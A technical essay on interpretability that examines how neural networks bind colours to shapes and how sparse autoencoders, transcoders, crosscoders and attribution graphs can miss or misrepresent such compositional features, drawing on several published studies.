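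A method that uses only the final output can miss pair detectors, even with a complete grid of pairs. Consider two networks with the same four pair latents in the layer under study. One network reads colour and shape separately in the next layer. The other has a detector for each pair there, then adds the two red detectors to produce the word "red" and the two square detectors to produce "square". In both networks, the "red square" latent raises "red" and "square" equally and leaves "blue" and "circle" unchanged. The size of these effects may differ between the networks, but cosine similarity ignores scale, so an algorithm that compares only output contributions will group the latents identically in both. To find the detectors, it has to compare the latents' effects on the next layer.

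The missing control is to run a grouping method on two such networks, one built to use attributes and the other to use pairs. A method that works should merge latents into colour and shape groups in the first network and keep the pairs separate in the second. The experimenter should also leave out some combinations when forming the groups, then test whether the groups predict the effect of interventions on those combinations.

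Random groups are too easy a comparison for testing whether the "red square" and "red circle" latents form a "red" supernode. The hardest alternative is to group "red square" with "blue square", which gives the same number of latents, in the same layer, with equally sensible labels. If the "red" supernode is real, the red pair should better predict effects on components that read colour, and the square pair should better predict effects on components that read shape.

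An experimenter could test the grouping method in a large model by starting with a dictionary that has separate latents for several colours and shapes. They would replace these latents with one for each combination of colour and shape, keep the reconstruction the same, and check whether the method recovers the original colours and shapes. This test assumes that the model processes the original latents separately, so the experimenter would first have to check their effects on the next layer, using every combination.

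## Scenes with two objects: which colour belongs to which shape

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same four attributes as a picture of a red circle and a blue square. If a layer represents each picture by adding up attribute directions, both pictures produce the activation vector **v**_R + **v**_S + **v**_B + **v**_C, which is (0, 0) in the two-number code. Every latent then has the same activation for both pictures, and the same attribution to every downstream feature. Neither a better dictionary nor a nonlinear later layer would help, because identical vectors lead to identical outputs.

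A network that can distinguish the two pictures must therefore store the pairing in some other way. Researchers use the term "binding" for representing which attribute belongs to which object when several objects are present.

A pair detector does not help if it reads the vector after the attributes of both objects have been summed. Suppose the four attributes have directions at right angles, and a neuron detects a red square shown alone by computing ReLU(red + square − 1) from the summed vector. The neuron outputs 1 for both of our two-object pictures, although only one contains a red square. Its output for the other picture is a binding error, in which a network detects an absent combination because the parts are present.

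The neuron would work if it processed each object before the network added the objects together. Suppose a layer does represent a scene as the sum of its objects' vectors. The two pictures then differ by

**x**_RS + **x**_BC − **x**_RC − **x**_BS

which is the interaction contrast for pictures of single objects. The interaction component is thus the only part of such a layer that records the pairing. An analyst studying one object could reasonably ignore a small interaction component, but with two objects it contains all the binding information in the layer.

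### Slots and echo features

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) survey the ways a network might combine features into larger structures and work out what a sparse dictionary would find in each case. They describe their arguments as conjectural.

One possibility is to give each object its own slot. If **x** is the vector for the first object and **y** the vector for the second, the network stores

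**r** = A**x** + B**y**

where A and B are fixed matrices that transform vectors in different ways. With red first and blue second, the two pictures become A(**v**_R + **v**_S) + B(**v**_B + **v**_C) and A(**v**_R + **v**_C) + B(**v**_B + **v**_S). They differ by (A − B)(**v**_S − **v**_C), which is zero only if both matrices treat the difference between square and circle in the same way.

An SAE trained on this layer would probably learn eight latents instead of four, because "red in the first slot" has the direction A**v**_R and "red in the second slot" has the direction B**v**_R. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. Two slots turn *m* features into 2*m* directions, and three slots produce 3*m*. In a high-dimensional space, random rotations make these directions nearly orthogonal, so a later layer can extract each one separately.

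Attention layers do something similar, because each head multiplies the information it copies by its own matrix. If a head with matrix A copies information from "red" to "square" in "red square", the vector at "square" might become **v**_S + A**v**_R. The similarity is only partial, because a head's matrix usually discards much of the vector and different heads need not use nearly orthogonal directions.

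Echo features make red harder to remove, because subtracting **v**_R from every token leaves A**v**_R in place. Later layers may depend on the two vectors to different degrees. Wattenberg and Viégas make this point about toxic text, where a probe trained on one kind of token might find only the echo of a toxicity feature. The best direction for predicting the model's behaviour would then differ from the best direction for changing it. They suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many latents onto their duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence of slots.

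Slots preserve the pairing, but a later layer still needs a nonlinear step to use it. If either object can come first, the vectors for the two orders add up to the same total for both pairings, (A + B)(**v**_R + **v**_S + **v**_B + **v**_C), so no weighted sum with a threshold can separate the pairings in every order. Two detectors can separate them if one fires when red and square are both in the first slot and the other fires when both are in the second. An attribution graph could show this as edges from "red in the first slot" and "square in the first slot" to the same detector. If the analyst merged the latents for red in the first and second slots into one supernode, the graph would no longer show the pairing.

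The two matrices might differ only in scale. If A doubles every vector and B leaves it unchanged, the red square and blue circle become 2**v**_R + 2**v**_S + **v**_B + **v**_C. The other picture becomes 2**v**_R + 2**v**_C + **v**_B + **v**_S. The same four latents are active in both, with no echo features, and only their activation values show which colour goes with which shape. An analysis that records only which latents are active would find no difference between the pictures.

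*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) studies a small transformer that copies ordered pairs and represents their order through the relative magnitudes of features. In one sparse autoencoder, a single latent tracked how much more the transformer attended to the first input than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling that latent made the model swap 49.8% of all outputs and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. This is good causal evidence, although it comes from a toy model. In a model of real pictures, a high value for "red" could also mean a vivid red, so an analyst would have to separate the strength of the colour from the order of the objects.

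### Products of colour and shape

A network can also multiply the two vectors. The outer product **xy**ᵀ is a table containing every entry of **x** multiplied by every entry of **y**. In the simplest case, colour is one number (red +1, blue −1) and so is shape (square +1, circle −1). The product is then 1 for a red square or a blue circle, and −1 for a red circle or a blue square. Adding the two objects' products gives 2 for the picture with a red square and a blue circle, and −2 for the picture with a red circle and a blue square. Adding their colours and shapes instead gives zero for both pictures.

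With longer vectors, a red square and a blue circle give the table **v**_R**v**_Sᵀ + **v**_B**v**_Cᵀ. If the shape vectors **v**_S and **v**_C have length one and are at right angles, multiplying this table by **v**_S returns **v**_R, so the network can in effect look up the square's colour.

The table is too big for a layer, since the product of two vectors with 1,000 entries each has a million entries. Theorists have proposed ways to compress it into a vector of the original length, which introduces some error. In a layer that stores this compressed vector, every pair of features can have its own direction, so *m* features give up to *m*² directions.

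A dictionary of pairs would describe this layer correctly, but it would probably miss rare combinations, such as "inspiring architecture", an example from Wattenberg and Viégas. It would also not show that all the directions follow from one rule. Wattenberg and Viégas hope researchers will find a way to factor pair latents into their parts, which would make such a dictionary much easier to understand.

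Evidence that networks trained in the ordinary way use products was mixed when they wrote. A study of the image-and-text model CLIP had largely negative results, while another study found signs of such structure in recurrent networks. They also cite Marks's finding that language models make many XORs linearly readable, which is relevant because a product of values of +1 and −1 is an XOR in different notation.

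### Identifiers shared between tokens

A transformer can keep the colours and shapes of two objects at separate tokens, rather than in one vector, and mark which ones belong together. Suppose the network adds an identifier **b**₁ to "red" and "square", and an identifier **b**₂ to "blue" and "circle". A later layer can then find the colour of the square by looking for the colour with the same identifier. This works only while the token vectors remain separate, because their sum is the four attribute vectors plus 2**b**₁ + 2**b**₂, whichever colour belongs to which shape.

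The idea comes from experiments on language models by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They hypothesised that the activations at a token are the sum of a content vector and an identifier vector:

Γ(*a*, *k*) = **f**(*a*) + **b**(*k*)

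Here *a* is the content, such as France, and *k* is the number of the pair.

They first replaced the activations at "France" with those at the corresponding word in another text. The model then associated Alice with the new country, as expected if the replacement carried the same identifier. Next, they changed the positional information as if the two names, or the two countries, had swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the pairing did not depend on the words' positions.

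To change the identifiers directly, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's activations from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the contents and leaves the difference between the identifiers, **b**(2) − **b**(1). They added this vector to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second, because the model now answered with the other person's city. Switching the names' identifiers had the same effect, and switching the identifiers of both names and countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

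These identifiers also worked across tasks. On the capitals task with three pairs in the text, accuracy was 88% with the task's own identifier vectors, 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and about 31% with random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, though one question-answering task used a different one.

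Wattenberg and Viégas worry that an SAE might miss such identifiers. Two identifiers only have to differ within a text, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next, leaving no stable direction. The identifiers in Feng and Steinhardt's tasks must have been fairly stable, because averaging over many texts would not have worked otherwise. An SAE trained on similar texts could plausibly learn a latent for "belongs to the first pair", but natural text may be less regular. In an experiment on LLaMA 13B, many mixtures of the identifier vectors also worked as identifiers, provided the mixtures were far enough apart.

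Even a perfect identifier latent would show the pairing only by being active at both "red" and "square", so an analyst has to compare tokens to see it. The latent itself would not indicate a colour or a shape.

Longer lists revealed other mechanisms. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used texts with up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They copied the last token's activations from one text into another, choosing the texts so that three hypotheses predicted different answers:

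- A positional mechanism looks up the group by its place in the list.
- A lexical mechanism looks up the group that contains the word in the question.
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the distribution of answers with an average similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A positional mechanism is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which moving words had little effect, because a token can carry the information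 "second pair" wherever it stands.

Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms helps. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so in "red square" information about red can reach "square", but not the reverse. The model could therefore answer "Which shape is red?" using a lexical match at "square", but would need a pointer back to "red" to answer "What colour is the square?" An SAE might find an echo feature for red at "square" in the first case, but the second would require a different explanation. Evidence that a model uses one mechanism to answer one question is thus weak evidence of how it binds colours to shapes in general.

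### Scenes in a single vector

Embedding models such as CLIP turn each image or caption into a single vector, so they cannot rely on identifiers at separate tokens. CLIP is trained to make the vectors of matching images and captions similar. The model recognises colours and shapes well, but often fails to match a scene of two objects to the caption that pairs them correctly. But probes trained on the image vectors alone, or on the caption vectors alone, can recover which colour belongs to which shape.

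*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that a scene's vector is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors. Such sums explained about 90% of the variance for captions and between 75% and 84% for one set of images, depending on whether the estimates took the objects' positions into account. With positions included, sums of attribute vectors alone explained 84% for captions and 71% for images. Information about which colour belongs to which shape must therefore come from the rather small remainder that the attribute sums leave unexplained, as the interaction contrast predicts.

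An intervention by Uselis and colleagues supports this. They subtracted the attribute vectors from the representation of each scene and trained new linear probes on what was left. For images, accuracy at recognising attributes fell from 94% to 5%, while accuracy at recognising whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. An interaction component lets a linear probe identify a red cube but not the colour red, because its values for red objects average to zero over the shapes, so no linear probe can give all of them the same positive score. However, probes on untrained image encoders already reached 71% accuracy on objects, so part of the object accuracy comes from the architecture and the probe.

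Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's CLIP vector from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects absent from the training data. The predictions usually contained the right attributes, but for images they contained the right objects less than 20% of the time, however wide the network. Apparently, no simple rule gives the interaction component for a new pair from its parts. If so, the image and text encoders have no common rule for unfamiliar pairs, and an SAE would need to learn each pair separately. The lack of a common rule could explain why CLIP can't match image and text vectors even if both contain the pairing. These conclusions depend on the kinds of predictor they tried, although decision-tree methods failed similarly.

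Encoders that use one vector can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and again tested them on new objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them in training before they recognised new ones accurately. With 125,000, accuracy went from below chance to nearly perfect when the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

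They then looked for a formula that described the successful encoders. Write *c*₁ and *s*₁ for the colour and shape of the first object, *c*₂ and *s*₂ for those of the second, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. An additive formula uses one vector per attribute:

**u**(*c*₁) + **u**(*s*₁) + **u**(*c*₂) + **u**(*s*₂)

It predicted the attributes but not the objects. Adding a product for each object, **v**₁(*c*₁) ⊙ **v**₁(*s*₁) + **v**₂(*c*₂) ⊙ **v**₂(*s*₂), worked much better. Best of all was adding a single product of all four vectors:

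**v**₁(*c*₁) ⊙ **v**₁(*s*₁) ⊙ **v**₂(*c*₂) ⊙ **v**₂(*s*₂)

The subscripts on **v** matter because multiplication gives the same result in any order. If "square" had the same vector in both positions, this last product would be the same for both pairings. The best formula therefore combines products with slots. Among about 500 trained models, those that the formula described well also tended to recognise new objects. On the original CLIP vectors, the formula recovered the attributes but almost none of the objects.

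### Measuring binding information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding in terms of information. Let *F* list which attributes are present in a scene, *O* list which objects are present, and *Z* be the network's representation. The binding information in *Z* is the mutual information I(*O*; *Z*), which measures in bits how much *Z* reduces uncertainty about the objects. Some of this reduction comes just from knowing the attributes. To exclude it, they use

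I(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = I(*O*; *Z*) − I(*F*; *Z*)

If our two pictures are equally likely, knowing which colours and shapes are present leaves one bit of uncertainty about which colour belongs to which shape. Slots encode that bit, but a sum of attribute directions does not.

We cannot tell from the definition alone whether a network has done any binding. The pixels of a picture determine its objects, so the raw image already contains all the binding information and no later layer can contain more. Layers differ in how much of this information they keep and how easily a particular kind of probe can extract it.

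Huang and colleagues tested the image model DINOv2 on crowded pictures, each with 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. The model produces one vector for each patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole image. The table shows how much of the binding information each probe recovered.

| Representation | Probe | All binding information | Beyond the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
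| Summary vector | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Patch vectors | Attention with a quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

An analyst with only a linear probe would have concluded that the summary vector contains almost no information about pairing. A quadratic probe can do better because it can multiply entries. For example, suppose a vector has one slot per object, and each slot holds a number for colour (red is 1, blue is −1) and a number for shape (square is 1, circle is −1). A red square and a blue circle give (1, 1, −1, −1) or (−1, −1, 1, 1), depending on their order. A red circle and a blue square give (1, −1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, 1, −1). No linear probe separates these pairings, but the product of the first two numbers is 1 for the first pairing and −1 for the second.

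A restricted version of the quadratic probe uses one matrix U for each colour and one matrix V for each shape, and scores a red square by the dot product of U_red **z** and V_square **z**, where **z** is the summary vector. With a sixth of the parameters, it recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for the unrestricted version. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of a conjunctive encoding built from colour and shape. But if each pair had a strong direction of its own, a linear probe should have found it. Slots fit the results better, because U_red could extract redness and V_square squareness from every slot, and their dot product would then count the slots containing both.

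Linear probes did recover objects in Uselis and colleagues' experiments on scenes with two objects. In scenes with 18 objects, the objects' contributions may hide an interaction component that is easy to read with two. The studies also used different images and probes, so a direct comparison is needed to test whether the number of objects explains the different results.

The high score for patch vectors is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because the probe may do the binding itself. Most patches show at most one object, so the probe can select the right patch and read both colour and shape from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure what someone can decode, which may differ from what the model uses.

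### Binding errors in a vision-language model

Vision-language models receive the patch vectors and still make binding errors, so later layers must sometimes fail to use the information. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about eight billion parameters. They showed it one letter at a time, in four colours and four shapes, with each combination at 81 positions, and averaged the vectors for each combination. They then compared the similarities between the 16 averages with two ideal patterns: a compositional one, in which objects that share a colour or a shape are moderately similar, and a conjunctive one, in which each object resembles only itself.

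The correlation was 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. A purely additive code would also score about 0.63 on the conjunctive pattern, so the second figure is not evidence that the model is partly conjunctive. The two ideal patterns themselves have a correlation of 0.63 if similarities are 1 for identical objects, ½ for objects that share one attribute and 0 for the rest, counting each object's similarity to itself. If a pair-specific component made up 30% of the variance, the correlation with the conjunctive pattern would rise to about 0.78, while the correlation with the compositional pattern would fall only from 1 to 0.98. Together, the two measured correlations suggest that any such component is small.

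This analysis can't show how the model keeps two objects apart, because each picture contained only one object and the averages removed its position. So Haputhanthri and colleagues also gave the model a search task, such as finding a green T among many other letters. The model attended mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. They conclude that overlapping representations interfere with attention and cause the binding errors. The attention pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since attending to partial matches is also a sensible way to search.

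To fix this, they trained the model to point to one object at a time, writing its coordinates, colour and shape before answering. They trained a second version to answer directly. When pictures contained one target, as in training, both versions were nearly perfect at finding it. Only the pointing version still worked when pictures contained more targets, which should have made the task easier. After training on at most ten objects, it also counted 11 to 15 well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for larger counts.

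When a model deals with one object at a time, a sum of colour and shape is enough to represent each object. The written list may also help, because it puts each object's colour next to its shape. Causal evidence that attention selects the objects comes from Molmo, another model trained to point. Replacing its attention pattern for one object with that for another made it more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The strongest effects came from a few attention heads in layer 19.

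### Explaining where attention goes

Attribution graphs normally omit this selection step, because they treat the attention pattern as fixed. Suppose someone asks a model for the colour of the square in a scene with a red square and a blue circle. Each object has its own token, and an attention head at the end of the question gives 95% of its attention to the red square and 5% to the blue circle. A later feature that promotes the answer "red" then receives an edge of 0.95 from the "red" latent and none from the "square" latent, so the graph does not show that the head attended to the red square because of its shape.

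Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this missing step. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is

score = **x**_qᵀ W **x**_k

where **x**_q is the vector at the token that is looking for information (the query), **x**_k is the vector at the token it might attend to (the key), and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If SAEs rebuild the two vectors as Σ *a*ᵢ**d**ᵢ and Σ *b*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, the score becomes

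score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (**d**ᵢᵀ W **d**ⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one query latent paired with one key latent. In the example, "square" in the question and "square" at the first object might contribute 3, and every other pair 0. The first object then scores 3 and the second scores 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives them about 95% and 5%.

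The analyst also needs to know which heads carried which edges. Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share of an edge by multiplying its attention to the source token by the effect of the information it copies. The number of possible routes through different heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between transcoders. The researchers avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and linking only neighbouring layers. Unlike transcoders, these SAEs don't provide exact linear attributions through the MLPs.

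Researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. "Yellow" paired with "banana" raised the attention scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, and "red" did the opposite. Strengthening a "red" latent and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

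This example resembles a colour-shape match, but it relies on knowledge from training, whereas nothing in a model's weights makes red fit this square better than this circle. If colour and shape are at separate tokens, the term for "red" with "square" has the same value in both of our two-object scenes, because both contain a red token and a square token. Only terms that involve something else, such as an identifier, a position or an echo feature, can differ between the scenes. If the SAE has no latent for the identifier, the contribution that distinguishes the scenes ends up in the error terms.

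Another prompt used by Kamath and colleagues shows an earlier step in binding. In a text about "Aunt Sally", some attention heads copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated a latent for "the previous token was 'Aunt'". The score terms linked "first name" latents at "Sally" to latents for titles at "Aunt", which explains why the heads attended to "Aunt". The activated latent closely resembles an echo feature, and a similar step could attach "red" to "square".

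The decomposition could also separate colour from shape in a dictionary of pairs. If "square" in the question contributes 3 when paired with either "red square" or "blue square", and 0 when paired with "red circle" or "blue circle", the head selects objects by shape, and the interaction contrast of the four contributions is zero. If only "red square" contributed, the head would be selecting that specific pair. As with ordinary attributions, the analyst needs all four combinations to tell these cases apart.

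The largest term can be irrelevant, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a latent for "object" adds 5 to the scores of both the red square and the blue circle. The scores become 8 and 5, but the softmax still gives 95% and 5%. A list sorted by size would put this term above the match between the two "square" latents. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains individual scores better than it explains the competition between tokens, and that finding important inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection.

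Their formula also leaves out positional information that some models add when they calculate attention scores. This omission may matter less for binding than for other tasks, because Feng and Steinhardt found that changing positional information had little effect on the pairing.

Kamath and colleagues leave the binding of entities to future work, but one of their interventions could be adapted to test how a model matches colours to shapes. In the "Aunt Sally" text, they removed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads calculated their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other aunts' names. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated for the earlier ones. A similar test for colour and shape would remove "square" from the red square's token and add it to the blue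 circle's, again only in the score calculation. If the heads find the colour by matching shapes, the answer should change from "red" to "blue", even though both colour latents keep their original values.

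## Circuits that use whole objects and attributes at once

Some computations in later layers may use colour and shape separately, while others use whole pairs from the same layer. Bushnaq has described a case like this involving circuits, which are groups of weights that each do one job, such as looking up a fact. In that case, no dictionary suits every computation, even if the analyst already knows all the features.

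### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model has features for 1,000 animals, each with its own direction, and only a few are active at a time. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional part of the activation space. The same part contains 50 directions for attributes such as furriness, size and length of tail, so each animal's direction is a mixture of attribute directions:

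**v**_elephant = Σ *c*ⱼ**u**ⱼ

Here **u**ⱼ is the direction of attribute *j*, and *c*ⱼ is the amount of that attribute in an elephant. If the attribute directions are at right angles to each other and every direction has length one, the squares of the 50 coefficients add up to 1. A typical coefficient then has a magnitude of about 1/√50, or 0.14, and may be positive or negative.

Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may trigger allergies. The size direction might apply to houses and economies as well as animals.

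This complicates the causal graph. Suppose there is one circuit for each of the 1,050 features. With animal latents, each animal circuit needs one main edge, but every attribute circuit needs an edge from each of the 1,000 animal latents, making 51,000 edges. With attribute latents, each attribute circuit needs one edge and each animal circuit needs 50, making 50,050. If every circuit could have its own latent, 1,050 edges would be enough.

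The individual edges to the size circuit are weak, with the elephant latent contributing only about 0.14. The elephant circuit also picks up about 0.14 from any other active animal, since random directions in 50 dimensions typically overlap by that much. The analyst can ignore this interference because a threshold can block it, but the weak edges to the size circuit carry its whole signal.

An SAE would favour animal latents over attribute latents, because representing an elephant takes either one animal latent with an activation of 1 or 50 attribute latents with a total activation of about 7.

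A dictionary of all 1,050 directions doesn't solve the problem. The animal latents can reconstruct the activation vector **x** on their own, and so can the attribute latents. If every latent has the value that its circuit reads, the dictionary therefore outputs 2**x**. Halving every activation corrects this, but the elephant circuit then gets half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from 50 attribute latents. The size circuit likewise gets half its input from animal latents, so every circuit appears to depend on both kinds of latent. A better encoder wouldn't help, and halving the decoder directions instead of the activations wouldn't either, since an attribution depends on the product of the two.

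The two-number code has the same problem if one later neuron reads colour, another reads shape, and a third reads the pair direction (1, 1)/√2. For a red square at (1, 1), the three neurons read 1, 1 and 1.41. A dictionary with these directions and activations would reconstruct the red square as (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2) instead of (1, 1).

Bushnaq traces the difficulty to three assumptions that researchers often make without noticing: each feature is a single number, a linear readout can recover it, and the activation vector is the sum of all the features times their directions. In the animal example, all 1,050 features satisfy the first two assumptions, so they are roughly linearly accessible in the terms used by Garg and colleagues, but the third assumption fails. Bushnaq guesses that this is common in language models because their circuits don't have to share one set of directions.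 But the example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real models work this way.

### Is an elephant more than its attributes?

Several readers objected that a model like this has no concept of an elephant. One argued that the attributes are the real units because only they can vary freely, so a dictionary should list them, just as it should list "red" and "triangle" rather than "red triangle". Another said that a circuit storing the fact that elephants fear mice would in effect check for grey, big, mammal and so on, which is a clumsy description but, on this view, an accurate one.

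Bushnaq replied that people may call the attributes the base units, but a network's neurons are base units in the same sense, and a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is complete but very hard to follow. On this view, some mixtures of attributes are special because circuits use them. This seems right about the graph, since each animal circuit needs 50 edges in an attribute dictionary whether or not "elephant" counts as a concept.

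The model can represent a tiny elephant approximately, although the readers also argued that it couldn't, because being large is part of what makes the vector an elephant. Suppose elephants have a size coefficient of 0.14, and "tiny" is the opposite of the size direction. If "tiny" is added to "elephant", the elephant circuit and a circuit for tiny things both read 0.86 from the resulting vector. By the same reasoning, a "cute rabbit" comes out slightly cuter than "cute" alone, which Bushnaq doesn't find strange. The model could also give tiny elephants their own direction, as if they were another species.

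The model can't combine an elephant with arbitrary values of all 50 attributes. If all the coefficients have the same size, reversing the sign of one reduces the elephant circuit's input from 1 to 0.96, reversing ten reduces it to 0.6, and reversing 25 reduces it to zero. Bushnaq accepts this limit but points out that random feature directions have a similar one. With random directions, each additional active feature can add about 0.14 of interference, so about seven can produce an error of 1.

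Bushnaq also suggested a version of the example in which the animals have separate labels. The subspace then has 100 dimensions, 50 for the attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random direction. Bushnaq thought the problem would remain, but hadn't checked carefully. Whether it does depends on what the animal circuits take as input. If they use only the labels, a dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes works, because the label part and the attribute part add up to the activation vector without counting anything twice. If they use the animal's whole direction, half of the elephant circuit's input comes from the attributes, and the graph again has many connections between attributes and animal circuits.

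A network can get a stronger signal by reading an animal's whole direction than by reading only its label. If the label and the attributes each make up half of the animal's squared length, reading the whole direction gives 1 for the right animal and typically about 0.1, positive or negative, for another. Reading only the label gives 0.71 for the right animal and again about 0.1 for another. But elephants and rhinoceroses share many attributes, which increases the overlap between their whole directions and could make the label more reliable for telling them apart.

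Another objection was that if fine-tuning taught the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble, new elephant circuits might include this attribute in the mixture they read, while the old circuit about mice would keep reading the old mixture. It would be hard to describe both with a tool that had labelled the old mixture "elephant". Bushnaq agreed that a good tool should show two related but distinct features, but noted that fine-tuning could also shift an elephant direction in a model with random feature directions. In either case, the shift would be small at first. If the Scrabble score becomes a 51st attribute of typical size, the old and new elephant directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. After 50 such additions, the similarity would fall to 0.71.

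One reader proposed describing each input with the shortest mixture of units. An ordinary rabbit would be "rabbit", and an unusually cute one would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This gives short descriptions of the activations, but it doesn't simplify the circuits, because an ordinary rabbit also affects the circuit that uses cuteness. If the description contains only "rabbit", that circuit still needs an edge from "rabbit" and another from every other animal.

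Bushnaq's own proposal is to find the circuits first and then identify the features from the directions that the circuits read and write. Before turning to that approach, we consider how much a dictionary can improve if its training includes information from later layers.

### Training dictionaries on more than one layer

An end-to-end SAE doesn't have to reconstruct the activation vector. Instead, training measures how much the network's output changes when the SAE's reconstruction **x̂** replaces **x**:

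loss = *D*(output from **x**, output from **x̂**) + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

*D* is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two outputs have the same probabilities. Some versions also compare activations in later layers, including the version used for the SAE that used two latents where an ordinary SAE used 593.

End-to-end training can discard information that the network never uses. If later layers use colour but not shape, latents for red and blue are enough to preserve the output. But if later layers use both, a dictionary of pairs and a dictionary of attributes both preserve the output exactly, so *D* is zero for each. The sparsity penalty then favours pairs, as it does in an ordinary SAE.

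A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each layer. A typical sparsity penalty multiplies the latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of these directions.

Attribution dictionary learning would instead look for latents whose attributions to later computations are sparse. One simple version penalises the sum of the latents' absolute attributions on each input.

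The table compares these penalties and a transcoder's penalty for a red square, assuming the next layer copies colour and shape from the two-number code along two separate directions of length one. Neither dictionary makes errors, so only the penalties differ.

| Method | Quantity penalised | Pairs | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Activations | 1.41 | 2 |
| Crosscoder on both layers | Activations times decoder lengths | 2.83 | 4 |
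| Transcoder | Activations | 1.41 | 2 |
| Attribution dictionary | Absolute attributions on each input | 2 | 2 |

The first three methods favour pairs even though the network uses colour and shape separately. Researchers at Apollo Research acknowledged this weakness in plain crosscoders and transcoders. A crosscoder can also pick up regularities in the data that no computation uses. For example, one of Apollo's readers described activations that lie on a curve in a layer whose MLP only rotates them. The curve appears both before and after the MLP, so a crosscoder would divide it into features even if the network processes the two coordinates separately.

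Transcoders can separate colour from shape if different MLPs handle them. An MLP that reads only colour gives the same output for a red square and a red circle. Two latents, "red" and "blue", can reproduce this output as sparsely for each picture as four latents for the colour-shape pairs, so a transcoder with a limited dictionary should learn the two colours.

Transcoders also avoid part of the problem with the animals, because they don't have to reconstruct their input. One latent can read the elephant direction and write facts about elephants, while another reads size and writes what follows from it. But if both latents are active for an elephant, replacing them with a single latent that writes both results will usually lower the L1 penalty, so the transcoder may merge the two circuits.

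The attribution penalty is the same for pairs and attributes because splitting a positive contribution into smaller positive parts doesn't change the total. Even a weak penalty on activations would then favour pairs. To favour attributes, the attribution penalty would have to count connections across all the pictures instead of adding up contributions on each one. One reader enthusiastic about attribution dictionary learning knew of nobody who had tried it on larger models, and the only related attempt mentioned in that discussion was the brittle one described earlier.

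### Keeping the latents that affect the loss

Analysts can also use information about later computation to select latents after training. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, started with a Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents. They considered only the latents in its smallest nested group. On each token, they scored a latent by

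|*a* (**g** · **d**)|

where *a* is its activation, **d** is its decoder direction scaled to length one, and **g** is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation vector. They took the 99th percentile of these scores over many tokens as the latent's overall score.

They then kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total. They froze the encoder weights of this core, reset everything else, and trained a new SAE. After seven rounds of this, 197 latents had made it into the core in both of the last two rounds. When they trained an SAE with a random core of the same size, its core latents gradually stopped firing, while the distilled core stayed in use. The distilled latents are therefore useful for reconstruction, but this control doesn't show that they match the features later layers use.

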